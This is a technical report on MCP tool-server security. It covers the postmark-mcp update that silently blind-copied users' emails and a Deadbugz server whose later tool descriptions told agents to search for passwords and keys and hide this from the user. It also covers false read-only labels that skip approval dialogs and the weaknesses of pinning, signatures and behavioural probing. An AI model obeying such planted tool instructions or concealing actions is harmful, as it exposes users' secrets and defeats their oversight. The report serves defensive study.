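| Tool in the dialog | `sendEmail` | `sendEmail` |
| Recipient in the dialog | The customer | The customer |
| Subject and text in the dialog | The reminder | The reminder |
| Who gets the email | The customer | The customer and an outside address |
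| What the server returns | A success message with the customer's address and the subject | The same message |

A careful reader could approve both calls, because everything in the dialog was true. The server's code added the outside address only after approval, when it assembled the email, so even someone who opened the full inputs would not have found it. The customer would not have noticed either, since email hides blind copies from the other recipients. The model received only a successful result. The copies did leave a trace in the email logs, where Snyk told users to look for them.

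In the code that Snyk published, a separate tool for emails based on templates does not have the extra line that copies emails. Koi's statement that the package copied every email is therefore slightly too broad.

### Estimating the number of people affected

Koi called its figures a "guestimate" and explained how it reached them:

1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

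Only the first number is a count. The share in active use and the number of emails are guesses, and the calculation treats each active download as a separate organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 organisations but describes them as 20% of 15,000 users, which would be 3,000.

The download count is also a poor guide to how many people used the package. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads, so the figure of 1,500 a week covers nearly all of them and was not a steady rate. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the counts include build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes how attackers exploit this by releasing many harmless versions in quick succession, each of which triggers automatic downloads. ReversingLabs, citing Tenable's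 research, reports that more than 700 versions of one malicious package drew roughly 50,000 downloads in three days, or about 70 per version.

The postmark-mcp package had 1,643 downloads over some 18 versions, or about 90 per version. The comparison is rough because robots may download some packages more often than others, but it suggests that automatic downloads could account for most of the total. The number of affected organisations may therefore be far below 300. Neither Koi nor Postmark named an affected organisation.

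### Which checks would have caught the copying

Even accurate labels would not have helped, because the correct labels for an email tool (not read-only, non-destructive and open-world) fit both versions. Postmark later added read-only, destructive and idempotent labels to all 24 tools of its genuine server, partly so that hosts could hold back real emails. A host that did so would have shown the person the same dialog before and after the update. Pinning the tool's definition would also have failed, because the two versions' definitions would have had matching fingerprints.

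Fixing the package version would have protected anyone who had installed 1.0.15 or earlier. But someone who first installed the package after 17 September and fixed that version would have locked in the copying. A fixed version doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either. *ProbeID* (2026), which presents a method for checking a tool's identity by its behaviour, reports that three tools behaved differently after four npm servers were reinstalled at their recorded versions. One possible cause is that a package's version number doesn't fix the versions of the libraries it uses. The settings of postmark-mcp accepted newer releases of all five of its libraries, whereas Postmark's genuine server now specifies exact versions of its three.

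Code review would have been the most direct check. The change was a single readable line containing an outside address, and Koi's automated scanner flagged the version that introduced it. But a reviewer would have had to read the npm package, because the GitHub project of the same name was Postmark's harmless original. They would also have had to review every update, and this publisher released about 18 versions in three days.

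Most network limits would have missed the copying because the server sent the blind copy through Postmark's own service, the one outside connection it needed to work. Snyk advised blocking the domain that received the copies, but a block on the user's network would not have stopped them because Postmark's machines delivered them. Rules about a tool's inputs could also have missed the copying. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a reference page by a company that sells controls for agents, recommends a list of approved recipients for a messaging tool. For `sendEmail`, such a rule would have checked the customer's address and allowed the call. An effective limit would have had to examine the email after the server's code had assembled it.

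The simplest protection was to check Postmark's official documentation before installation. Postmark advises against using any package that claims to come from Postmark but isn't listed there. Following this advice would have kept people away from the harmless versions as well as the harmful ones, but it would not help against a genuine supplier who turns malicious. To guard against that, a user could send a test message after each update and look for extra recipients in the email log.

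### Later cases

A second package changed in an update the same month. According to Koi, mcp-runcommand-server, which lets an agent run commands on the user's computer, was harmless when it first appeared on 6 September 2025. An update on 30 September also gave an outsider control of the computer, while the original tool kept working as described. Checkmarx's *NPM Malware Alert* confirms that the package was malicious from version 1.0.6 and credits the researcher Bruno Dias with reporting it to npm on 1 October.

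This package was harmless for 24 days, much longer than postmark-mcp, and Koi reports that it was installed hundreds of times in that period. But researchers noticed the harmful version within about a day, so fewer people may have updated to it. The harm could also begin during installation, before the host had started the server or asked the user to approve any tool call.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that appeared in August 2026 with two harmless text tools. After a client had made three tool calls, the server returned new tool descriptions telling the agent to look for passwords and keys and hide this from the user. The server's code had contained these instructions from the start, so pinning its version would not have prevented the change. A brief test would also have missed it, but a host that compared the new definitions with the approved ones would have detected it.

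The server also declared support for notifying hosts when its tool list changes. An attacker can get new instructions to the model only if the host fetches the list again, so hosts that do this in response to a notice without asking the user make this kind of attack easier.

The attacker tried to spread the server through 23 proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub, all made within 74 minutes on 10 August. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, 19 were closed, four were still open, and none had been merged. There is no evidence that the attempt reached anyone who had approved the server.

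Other malicious MCP servers did not depend on a change after approval. Korolevski (2025), in *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, reports three servers, downloaded 1,600 times in total, that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Their documentation mentioned the outside connection, perhaps to make it look legitimate. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, describes malware that installed its own MCP server in code assistants such as Cursor and left the approved servers alone.

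### Whether anyone has confirmed a rug pull

As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no confirmed rug pull with a named victim. It classed postmark-mcp as a package that was compromised on first installation, not as a definition that changed after approval. Its main example was a demonstration by Invariant Labs, in which a server offering a random fact of the day changed its definition the second time it was loaded. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) does list the Postmark case among rug pulls, which it defines as changes to previously trusted servers after people have adopted them.

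Much of the disagreement is about whether a change in behaviour is enough. Invariant Labs originally used the term for changes to a tool's description, so postmark-mcp does not qualify, because its definition stayed the same. Shen and colleagues explicitly include code that gains a hidden malicious function behind the same tool interface, which is what happened with postmark-mcp. The broader sense suits this case because a person who approves an email tool cares about who receives the email.

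PolicyLayer counts a change in behaviour as one of two forms of rug pull, so its exclusion of postmark-mcp must rest on when people installed the package. Someone who installed it on 16 September and then updated had approved a harmless tool that later became harmful. Someone who first installed it on 20 September got the copying from the start, so nothing changed after approval and the case is a misdeclaration. The published figures do not separate the two groups, but the harmful version was available for about eight days and the harmless ones for only two, so the group that started with the harmful version may well be larger.

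*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes rug pulls as attacks that researchers have shown to be feasible in the lab. But its definition, a harmless server that later turns hostile, fits both postmark-mcp and mcp-runcommand-server, so it is reasonable to say that two suppliers have carried out rug pulls in public packages. These rug pulls probably affected people who had approved the harmless versions, but this is not proven.

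Requiring a named victim is a demanding standard for this kind of attack. The sender saw a success message and the recipient saw an ordinary email, so an affected company would have had to search its logs to discover the attack, and would then have had little reason to announce it.

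## How often listed servers change after publication

Confirmed rug pulls are rare, but honest suppliers change their servers frequently. If a host asks for approval again after every change, how often it interrupts people depends mostly on how often these harmless changes occur. Frequent harmless changes also make a hostile one easier to miss, because someone who has approved fifty harmless updates will probably not read the next one closely.

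Two studies from 2026 measured change in the official MCP registry. A registry entry contains the server's name, its version, a description of at most 100 characters, and the package to install or the address to connect to. It does not contain tool definitions, so neither study could show whether a supplier had changed a tool's description, inputs, labels or code.

### Half of the servers with several versions

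Kraishan copied the whole MCP Registry in August 2026, when it had 21,643 servers and 72,606 versions going back to September 2025. The registry's rules require suppliers to publish a new version instead of editing a published one, so an entry with a single version cannot have changed. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
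|---|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of these servers changed silently, which means that a meaning or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every reworded description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had reworded theirs.

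The 370 moved addresses matter more. These servers kept their registry names, but their entries now point to a different hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the machine. Kraishan calls this the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull but expects that most cases were routine migrations, though the registry does not show whether a given move was a migration or a takeover.

It is less clear how many existing users such a move affects. A host's settings for a remote server normally contain the server's address, so the host keeps contacting the old address until someone edits the settings. The move affects people who install the server later and anyone whose host looks up the address in the registry again.

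Among servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days. This median excludes servers that never changed and doesn't measure time from installation, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed the same day. Many of these early changes are probably corrections to a new listing, and someone who installs the server six months later will never encounter them.

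### One entry in eight within a month

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Bharti fingerprinted each full entry and, separately, its description, then counted how many of the servers present on a given date later changed.

| Time since the starting date | Entry changed | Description changed |
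|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for entries is the most reliable, since three separate periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures are based on servers from the first days of the study, when the registry was much smaller. Bharti runs a commercial service that screens registry descriptions, but he has released the data behind these figures.

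Three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, about 30 times as many per server as the rest. Because the same servers change repeatedly, calculating a monthly figure from a daily one is misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each day's changes were spread over the servers at random, 35.8% of entries would have changed within 30 days, three times the share that Bharti measured.

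New servers also change more often than established ones. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. This fits Kraishan's finding that first changes often come on the day of publication. Waiting a few weeks before installing a new server avoids many of these early changes.

### Why 51.1% and 11.9% are compatible

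The two headline figures differ mostly because they have different denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes 12,743 servers with only one version. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21.0% of the whole registry, close to Bharti's 19.1% after 89 days.

The match is not exact, because the studies cover different periods and fields. Kraishan looked back over up to eleven months, but only at descriptions, packages and addresses. Bharti's fingerprint covers the full entry, so a new version number alone would presumably change it. By Kraishan's count, descriptions changed for 15.0% of all servers, compared with 6.9% in Bharti's 89 days. Kraishan's longer period could plausibly explain the difference.

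Bharti's figures are more useful for approval because they cover a fixed group of servers over a stated period. Someone who has just approved a server wants to know how likely it is to change in the next month, which Kraishan's figures don't show.

Both studies also cover only a small part of the MCP ecosystem. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched package libraries, server directories, public configuration files and other sources in November 2026 and found 101,363 remote addresses that responded without a login and 122,656 packages with a published release. Servers outside the official registry may change more or less often than those in it.

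### Changes to the tools themselves

A supplier can rewrite every tool on a server without changing the server's registry description. To measure such changes, researchers have to install old versions of a server and compare their tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, to prepare a test of how well agents cope with changing tools. Of the tools in the servers' earliest versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone. The most common change was rewording a tool's description, followed by adding a new tool.

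The combined 54.6% can't be compared directly with Kraishan's 51.1%, because it is a share of tools rather than servers. It is also not a monthly rate, since Liu and colleagues compared each server's first version with its last, across an average of 18 versions. The 22.1% of tools that disappeared pose no approval problem, because nobody can call a tool that no longer exists. A host might need to ask again about the 32.5% that changed, along with any tools that suppliers added.

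Remote servers can change without any action by the user. Google Cloud says the tools on its remote servers, including their names, descriptions and required inputs, can change "at any time and without warning". It promises notice only for changes to the server's address, and advises developers not to build anything that depends on a particular tool name or description. This policy is reasonable for a legitimate supplier, since it can improve its tools without waiting for anyone. But many hosts remember approvals by tool name, which Google Cloud tells developers not to rely on.

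Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server's name disappeared from the registry and later returned, 43 of them with a different entry. A host that records approvals only by server name would apply the old approval to the returning server. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, which makes it harder for a stranger to claim an abandoned name, but Bharti's data do not show who owned the names before they disappeared and after they returned.

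### Ten servers for a month

Suppose a person has ten servers from the registry, and their host asks for approval again whenever a server's entry has changed. If q is the chance that one entry changes within 30 days, the expected number of changed entries is 10q. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

| What makes the host ask again | q | Changed servers expected | Chance of at least one |
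|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the entry | 11.9% | 1.2 | 72% |
| A change to the description | 3.3% | 0.3 | 29% |

Answering one question a month is a light burden, much lighter than answering the many that a rule based on labels can produce. But the estimate depends on several assumptions.

The estimate treats the ten servers as a random draw from the registry. A person with mostly new servers would see more changes, and a person with older ones fewer. The estimate also assumes that the servers change independently. If five of them come from one company that updates everything on the same day, the expected number stays at 1.2, but the changes cluster, so a month with none becomes more likely.

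The calculation also counts each server once, however often it changes. If the host prompted the user after every change, the typical daily rate of 1.47% would produce about 4.4 prompts a month for ten servers. Most people would see fewer, because a small group of servers accounts for most of the changes. There is about a 60% chance that none of the ten is among the 5% of servers that change most often. A person who has one of those servers could get more prompts about it than about the other nine combined.

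The weakest assumption is that changes to a registry entry are a good proxy for changes to the tools. A host checking for changes after approval would compare tool definitions, which seem to change much more often than registry entries. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) extracted the definitions from 604 releases of 39 server packages published between January 2025 and September 2026. It then counted how often a host would ask for approval again if it compared every definition with the approved one.

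| Reason for the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| The tool's input format changed | 1,197 |
| Only its description or title changed | 807 |
| The tool was new | 907 |
| Total | 2,911 |

Averaged over 21 months, this is about 3.6 questions per package per month, or 36 per month for a person with ten such packages. The true number could be higher, because the researchers sampled at most 20 releases of each package and would have missed any change that a supplier made and reversed between two sampled releases.

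However, these packages are not typical. They are the official reference servers and the most downloaded servers from other suppliers on npm, and the two groups differed sharply. The reference servers produced 109 questions about existing tools in 337 updates, while the others produced 1,895 in 228 updates. One server added the same two inputs to 37 of its tools, which would mean 37 questions about one change.

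A host could greatly reduce the number of questions by asking once per update and listing all the changed tools together. The same ten packages would then produce at most seven questions a month, but each question would be longer. In Afsar's random sample of local servers, the median server had eight tools and one in twenty had 46 or more, so a person might have to review dozens of changes at once. Ten servers could therefore produce as few as one question a month or as many as 36, depending mostly on what the host compares, how it groups the changes, and how actively the suppliers develop their servers.

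### Routine updates that look like attacks

Rare hostile changes are hard to pick out because ordinary updates often do what an attacker would want to do. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands, added an input that selects the program used to run them. Firecrawl added an input for a web address to which the service can send data. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 such changes among those that kept all earlier calls working. Each added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. The researchers present these as features of real servers, not as attacks, but a person who saw them in an approval dialog could not easily tell them from attacks.

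Honest updates can also reverse what a call does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two versions of GitHub's own server. If a call gives only a name for a new code repository, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. The update makes the tool safer, so a rollback removes that protection. In one test, the model prepared a call under version 1.4, but an ordinary rollback restored version 1.3 before the call ran. The server then requested a public repository, although the call had not changed.

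In that case the tool's definition changed along with its behaviour. Kim and Kang also found updates that changed a tool's behaviour but not its definition. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call change the database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 blocks the same call. The change was a fix, but a host that compares definitions would not have detected it, or the blind copy in postmark-mcp.

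Comparing a tool's answers over time has the opposite problem of detecting too many changes. *ProbeID* reports that 7 of 59 tools answered the same calls differently during a 77-day test, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. Three of these were the tools whose answers changed after a reinstallation. Another three report the weather, so their answers should change. The last recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers drifted until, by day 55, they had nothing in common with the original ones. None of these changes suggests an attack, but a host that asked for approval again after every different answer would repeatedly ask users to reapprove the weather tools.

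The number of routine changes also makes it hard for people to stay alert. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes in the registry. If, to take a hypothetical figure, ten of them had been hostile, a person who reviewed every change would have seen one attack in about 1,660 changes. The true number of attacks would have to be far larger before a typical change deserved suspicion.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness, such as accepting network connections without a login. But this points more to careless development than to malice, as Kraishan also suggests. The scanner behind the figure was also wrong in 44% of the findings Kraishan checked by hand. Frequent change is poor evidence of an attack, though it might be a reason to look more closely at a server.

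### No overt poisoning in 14,353 servers

The same scanner found no tool poisoning in 14,353 servers whose source code was available on GitHub. It searched for tool descriptions containing commands to ignore earlier instructions, hide the model's actions from the user or read password files first. Kraishan calculates that the true share of servers with such text is probably no higher than 0.03%, or about four servers.

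That limit is too low. The scanner could search only the tool descriptions it managed to extract, which came from 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, or about a third. For those repositories alone, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scanner also matched fixed word patterns, so an attacker could avoid it by rewording the instructions. The manual checks don't show how much poisoning it would catch, because there were no examples to test it on.

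Even so, openly poisoned descriptions like those researchers have demonstrated seem to be very rare in the official registry. A person who installs a listed server is much more likely to get one that lacks a login or has an inaccurate description than one with hidden instructions for the model.

The scan is weak evidence about malicious changes, though. It covered the code as it stood in August 2026, so a server that became malicious in October would count as clean. The search for poisoned text would also have missed postmark-mcp, because its harmful version contained no instructions for the model. The scan was more likely to catch a server like the one Fogel described, whose code contained the malicious descriptions from the start.

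Kraishan did not contact any of the 370 servers that moved to a different hostname, so the census cannot show who runs the new addresses or what their tools now do.

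## Directory review, fingerprints and signatures for tool definitions

Few users will investigate why a server's address or tools have changed. Companies that run server directories can do some of this work for users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all review servers before listing them. Hosts can also compare tool definitions themselves or accept only definitions that the supplier has signed.

### What directories check before listing a server

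OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and Codex lists plugins, which are packages that can include an MCP server. Publishers must verify their identity before submitting a plugin. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a true or false value for every tool's read-only, destructive and open-world labels, so there are no missing values for a host to misinterpret.

OpenAI also defines some labels more strictly than the protocol does. A tool that sends messages nobody can recall must be labelled destructive. A tool like `delete_note` can't be labelled non-destructive just because it moves notes to a bin from which they can be restored. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also lists writing logs among the actions that rule out a read-only label. Most web services keep some kind of log, so a reviewer who applied this rule literally would find few read-only tools.

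To submit a server to OpenAI, the publisher runs a scan that copies the server's tool definitions, including labels, into the submission. OpenAI may then review them automatically or by hand. Its list of common reasons for rejection includes labels that don't appear to match a tool's behaviour, and a developer quotes such a rejection in the forum thread *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. OpenAI's guidelines no longer require publishers to justify each label in writing, but its review page still refers to these justifications.

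The reviewers see only what the server does when they call it. The publisher provides a working address, test prompts with expected answers and a demo account with sample data. Neither document mentions source code. A reviewer who searches the demo account for "boiler" will get the right answer even if `search_notes` also deletes duplicates. The reviewer could notice the deletion only if the sample data contained duplicates, and the publisher chooses that data.

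Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and the applicable label, read-only or destructive. According to Anthropic, these labels determine permissions in Claude. Read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always trigger a prompt. A false read-only label can therefore remove the confirmation dialog in Claude, as it does in Codex CLI and VS Code.

Anthropic also rejects tools that combine safe and unsafe types of web request. A supplier would have to split such a tool into one that reads and at least one that writes. This is a simpler answer to the `manage_files` problem than Morrow's proposal to label each call separately, because each new tool can have an accurate label without extra messages.

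By default, Anthropic lists a submission as a "Community" connector after only an automatic scan. It may select especially useful connectors for "Verified" review, in which people test each tool, but it warns that even this is not a security audit. Tools run the same way under either status, so a read-only label that no person has tested can still let a tool run without confirmation. In its answers to developers, Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. An automatic check can easily find a missing label, but finding a false one requires evidence of how the tool behaves.

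Microsoft runs several programmes, including a gallery of "federated" connectors that let Microsoft 365 Copilot search outside services. In this gallery, Microsoft enables only tools that search and fetch, and each tool must have the read-only label. An administrator at each customer must also approve the connector. In a separate certification programme, Microsoft tests every tool with credentials from the publisher and checks that its behaviour matches the documentation. This testing is more thorough than Anthropic's default scan, although the published process doesn't mention labels.

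### When a listed tool changes

OpenAI periodically fetches the tools of published plugins and compares them with the definitions it has on record. It removes deleted tools immediately, holds back new tools until they pass automated checks, and keeps the old definition of a changed tool until the new one passes. The update then goes live without a new plugin version or an administrator's approval. Company workspaces instead use a frozen snapshot, which changes only with an administrator's approval.

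However, OpenAI copies only the definition. Calls still go to the live server, so new code can run while the model and the user see the old definition. OpenAI asks publishers to keep their servers compatible with the old definition during this gap. A publisher who changes only the code doesn't need a new review if the tool still fits its published definition, so comparing definitions would miss a change like the blind copy in postmark-mcp. Moving to another hostname requires a new plugin and a new review, which would catch moves like those Kraishan found in 370 registry entries.

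Anthropic leaves more to the supplier, telling developers to put tool changes on their own servers without resubmitting them. A reviewer approves edits to the directory listing, including the tool names shown there, but the tools themselves can change before that approval. An earlier version of this guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits that phrase, and Anthropic's directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" but doesn't specify how often they happen.

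Each update to a plugin in Anthropic's directory goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission, and the directory keeps the old version until it publishes the new one. Local servers can enter the directory only inside a plugin, so any server code in the plugin's files is scanned again with every update. Remote servers, which can change without the user installing anything, don't get this scan when their tools change.

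Microsoft is also delivering tool changes to users faster. Under its older arrangement, the developer of an agent had to republish it, which took days or weeks, before users saw a changed tool. With "dynamic tool discovery", Microsoft fetches definitions during use, compares them with the last known set, screens the changes for harmful content and hidden instructions to the model, and applies them almost immediately. In describing the screening, Microsoft does not mention checking whether a tool's labels match its behaviour.

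Microsoft introduced dynamic tool discovery first for its own agents. Microsoft's *Dynamic Tool Discovery for Declarative Agents and Federated Copilot Connectors* announces that support for federated connectors will come later, while itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, includes them in a rollout due to finish by July 2026. Administrators can see that an agent's tools may change, but they can prevent this only by blocking the whole agent. The server can also give different users different tools, so an administrator may not have seen the list that an employee gets.

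| Programme | Labels required | Check before listing | Change to a listed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plugins | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each true or false | Automated or manual review | Goes live after automated checks |
| Anthropic Community connectors | Read-only or destructive, whichever applies | Automatic scan | Goes live without resubmission |
| Anthropic Verified connectors | The same | People also test each tool | Goes live without resubmission |
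| Microsoft federated connectors | Read-only on every tool | Microsoft's review, then the customer's administrator | Automated screening, where dynamic discovery applies |
| Microsoft certified servers | None mentioned | Automated checks, then a test of each tool | The publisher must resubmit new tools and significant changes |

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* counted 12 listed tools whose labels changed from read-only to write-capable in about six weeks of 2026. When a supplier honestly relabels a tool this way, Claude becomes more likely to ask the user for approval. Changing a label from write-capable to read-only can stop Claude from asking, and Anthropic's rules let a supplier make that change without resubmitting the connector.

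### Pinning a definition

A host that pins definitions can detect such a change without help from a directory. The process has five steps.

1. The host normalises the definition. Two copies can contain the same fields in a different order, so the host sorts the fields and removes meaningless spaces.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the result with a hash function such as SHA-256. Identical text always produces the same short code, and nobody has a practical way to find two different texts with the same code.
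3. When the person approves the tool, the host stores the fingerprint under the names of the server and the tool.
4. Whenever the host fetches the definition again, it repeats the first two steps and compares the new fingerprint with the stored one.
5. If they differ, the host blocks the tool, shows the person what has changed and asks again. If the person agrees, the new fingerprint replaces the old one.

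For example, the note-keeping supplier changes one label on `delete_note` a month after approval. The fingerprints in this table are invented and shortened, and the definition omits the input format to save space.

| | At approval | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised definition | `{"annotations":{"destructiveHint":true,"openWorldHint":false,"readOnlyHint":false},"description":"Delete a note","name":"delete_note"}` | `{"annotations":{"destructiveHint":false,"openWorldHint":false,"readOnlyHint":false},"description":"Delete a note","name":"delete_note"}` |
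| Fingerprint | `7b1e…` | `c402…` |
| Codex CLI's default rule, without pinning | Asks | Runs without asking |
| The same rule, with pinning | Asks, then stores `7b1e…` | Finds the mismatch and asks again |

The host must compare fingerprints before it applies its label rule, or the changed label will already have switched off the dialog. It should also keep the approved text, because a fingerprint shows only that something changed. With the approved and new texts, the host can tell the person that the supplier no longer calls `delete_note` destructive, which is much more useful than repeating the original question.

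Pinning detects changes only in the fields included in the fingerprint. A fingerprint of the name and description would be the same before and after this change. In the personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 found that pinning only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight test changes. For instance, descriptions of individual inputs can contain instructions that the model reads but the dialog doesn't show.

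The timing of the comparison matters too. According to OpenSyber, which makes *mcp-watch*, several commercial scanners fingerprint definitions once per session, so they would miss a change made mid-session. Aegis, a program that enforces rules on tool calls, is advertised as checking every call. Both descriptions come from companies or projects promoting their own tools. Even a check on every call helps only if the program has a fresh definition to compare, and hosts often reuse a stored list.

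MCP does not require any of this. ReversingLabs quotes Dan Graves, chief product officer of the security company WitnessAI, who points out that software suppliers adopted checksums and signed packages decades ago. Some hosts and developers have added pinning, mostly through separate tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| MCP-Scan | Fingerprints installed tools and detects changes between scans |
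| Vercel's AI SDK | Gives developers one function that fingerprints tools and another that detects changes |
| ai-tool-guard | Stores fingerprints when a developer releases an agent and blocks tools that differ later |
| Aegis | Compares fingerprints on every call, by its own account |
| mcp-watch | Keeps a local history of definitions for seven days and reports changes |

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* and ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* describe the first and third of these tools, and *ProbeID* cites Vercel's two functions. An SDK function protects users only after a developer builds it into a host and decides what should happen after a mismatch. A seven-day history is short compared with approvals that can last for months.

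Pinning can't correct a label that was false at approval. It can also work against a careful supplier who later corrects the label, because the correction will trigger a question while the false label didn't.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint can show that a definition changed but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a digital signature. The supplier signs the definition with a private key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. An impostor who copies the definition can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

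The signed text includes the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. Any change to this text requires a new version with a new signature. The host keeps the approved version number and a fingerprint, and the proposal's sample code uses them to determine when to ask for approval again.

| What the host finds | What the sample code does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
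| A tool the person has never approved | Asks |
| Same version and same content | Accepts it without asking |
| Same version but different content | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| Newer version | Asks again |
| Older version | Records a warning and leaves the decision to the host's policy |

Two of these rules look too lenient. If the content changes under the same version number but the signature is valid, someone with the supplier's key has broken the rule against changing a published version. A cautious host would refuse that tool rather than ask the person to judge it. An older version can also be dangerous, as Kim and Kang's GitHub rollback showed, so a host should at least ask the person about it.

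ETDI can also use OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. A trusted identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues the tool a signed token that lists the tool's name, version and permissions (scopes). The person approves those permissions along with the tool. If the supplier later wants more permissions, it needs a new token and version, and the host prompts the person to approve again. The identity provider can also revoke the token if an attacker is known to have taken over the supplier.

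ETDI protects less against code changes than the paper suggests. A tool definition can include a fingerprint of the service's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. A supplier who adds a new type of request has to change the contract and therefore the fingerprint. But in the paper's wallpaper example, the supplier could start searching the user's documents without changing the contract, the definition or the version number. The signature would still be valid, and the host would have no reason to ask the user for approval again. Something outside the definition would have to block access to the documents.

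Bhatt and colleagues published a demonstration based on MCP's Python SDK, but the protocol's tool format still has no field for a signature or a version number. *ProbeID* reports that the June 2026 charter of MCP's security interest group listed tool identity and changes during use as open problems. A speaker at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) proposed a related approach, signed tool lists, as part of a wider design that builds on Microsoft's work in Windows.

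Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that MCP servers in the Windows registry would need signed code and a verified package identity, and could not change their tool definitions while running. The last rule would forbid the server in Fogel's *Deadbugz* from returning new descriptions after three calls. Microsoft opened a public preview of MCP on Windows in November 2025 (*Furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers, governed by security*, 2025), but its documentation still calls the registry a prerelease product.

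Microsoft (2026) explains that a signed Windows package contains a list of fingerprints for all its files, and that the signature protects this list. Changing one line of code would therefore invalidate the signature. Signing the whole package protects a local server much better than signing only its definition. However, the signature doesn't cover a remote service that the server contacts, and the publisher can still sign a harmful update.

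### ProbeID: repeating test calls

*ProbeID* (October 2026) tries to detect changes that signatures and pinned definitions miss. When someone first admits a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid test calls and records the answers. Later it chooses some of these calls at random, repeats them and compares the answers with the recorded ones. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps. The comparison uses the average difference

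d̂ = (1/m) Σ d(aᵢ, rᵢ)

where m is the number of tests, aᵢ is the answer to test i now and rᵢ is the recorded answer. Each difference d ranges from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. When ProbeID checks a single tool, it accepts the tool if

d̂ ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is the normal difference between two answers from the genuine tool, and δ is the accepted risk of error, which the researchers set at 5%. For a tool that always gives the same answers, s is 0, so the limit on the average difference is 0.06 with 512 tests and 0.51 with seven. With a single test the limit is 1.36, above the largest possible difference, so ProbeID would accept any answer.

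The averaging makes rare misbehaviour hard to catch. If a tool gives a completely wrong answer to one call in twenty, the average difference is about 0.05, which is below the limit even with 512 tests. When the researchers made 22 local tools misbehave at this rate, 14 passed. They later found stricter statistical limits, but the tests still can't catch a change unless they include an input that triggers it.

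The team also tried ProbeID with a working agent on 16 tasks, using servers altered to return wrong values.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with wrong values, among those the team could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks affected | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | 0 | 102 |

The remaining errors came from two tools whose tests never triggered the altered behaviour. One needed stored data that the tests hadn't created, and the other had an input format that allowed only seven different tests. The benchmark still scored every task as a success, with or without ProbeID, so a developer who looked only at task scores would not have noticed the wrong values.

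The eleven-week test of 59 real tools described earlier also repeated recorded calls. After 24 hours, 12 tools gave different answers. The researchers excluded tools that stayed within their normal variation and two that had failed because of the test setup. That left four tools with real changes: the three weather tools and the one that recommends Amazon documentation.

The other three of the seven changed only when the team reinstalled their servers at the recorded versions, and the changes were in the error messages for invalid inputs. The servers' software kit accepts two major versions of the library that writes these messages. The reinstallation apparently brought in a different one, though the team had not recorded the earlier version. The change was minor, but a harmful change in a library could arrive the same way, without a change in the server's version.

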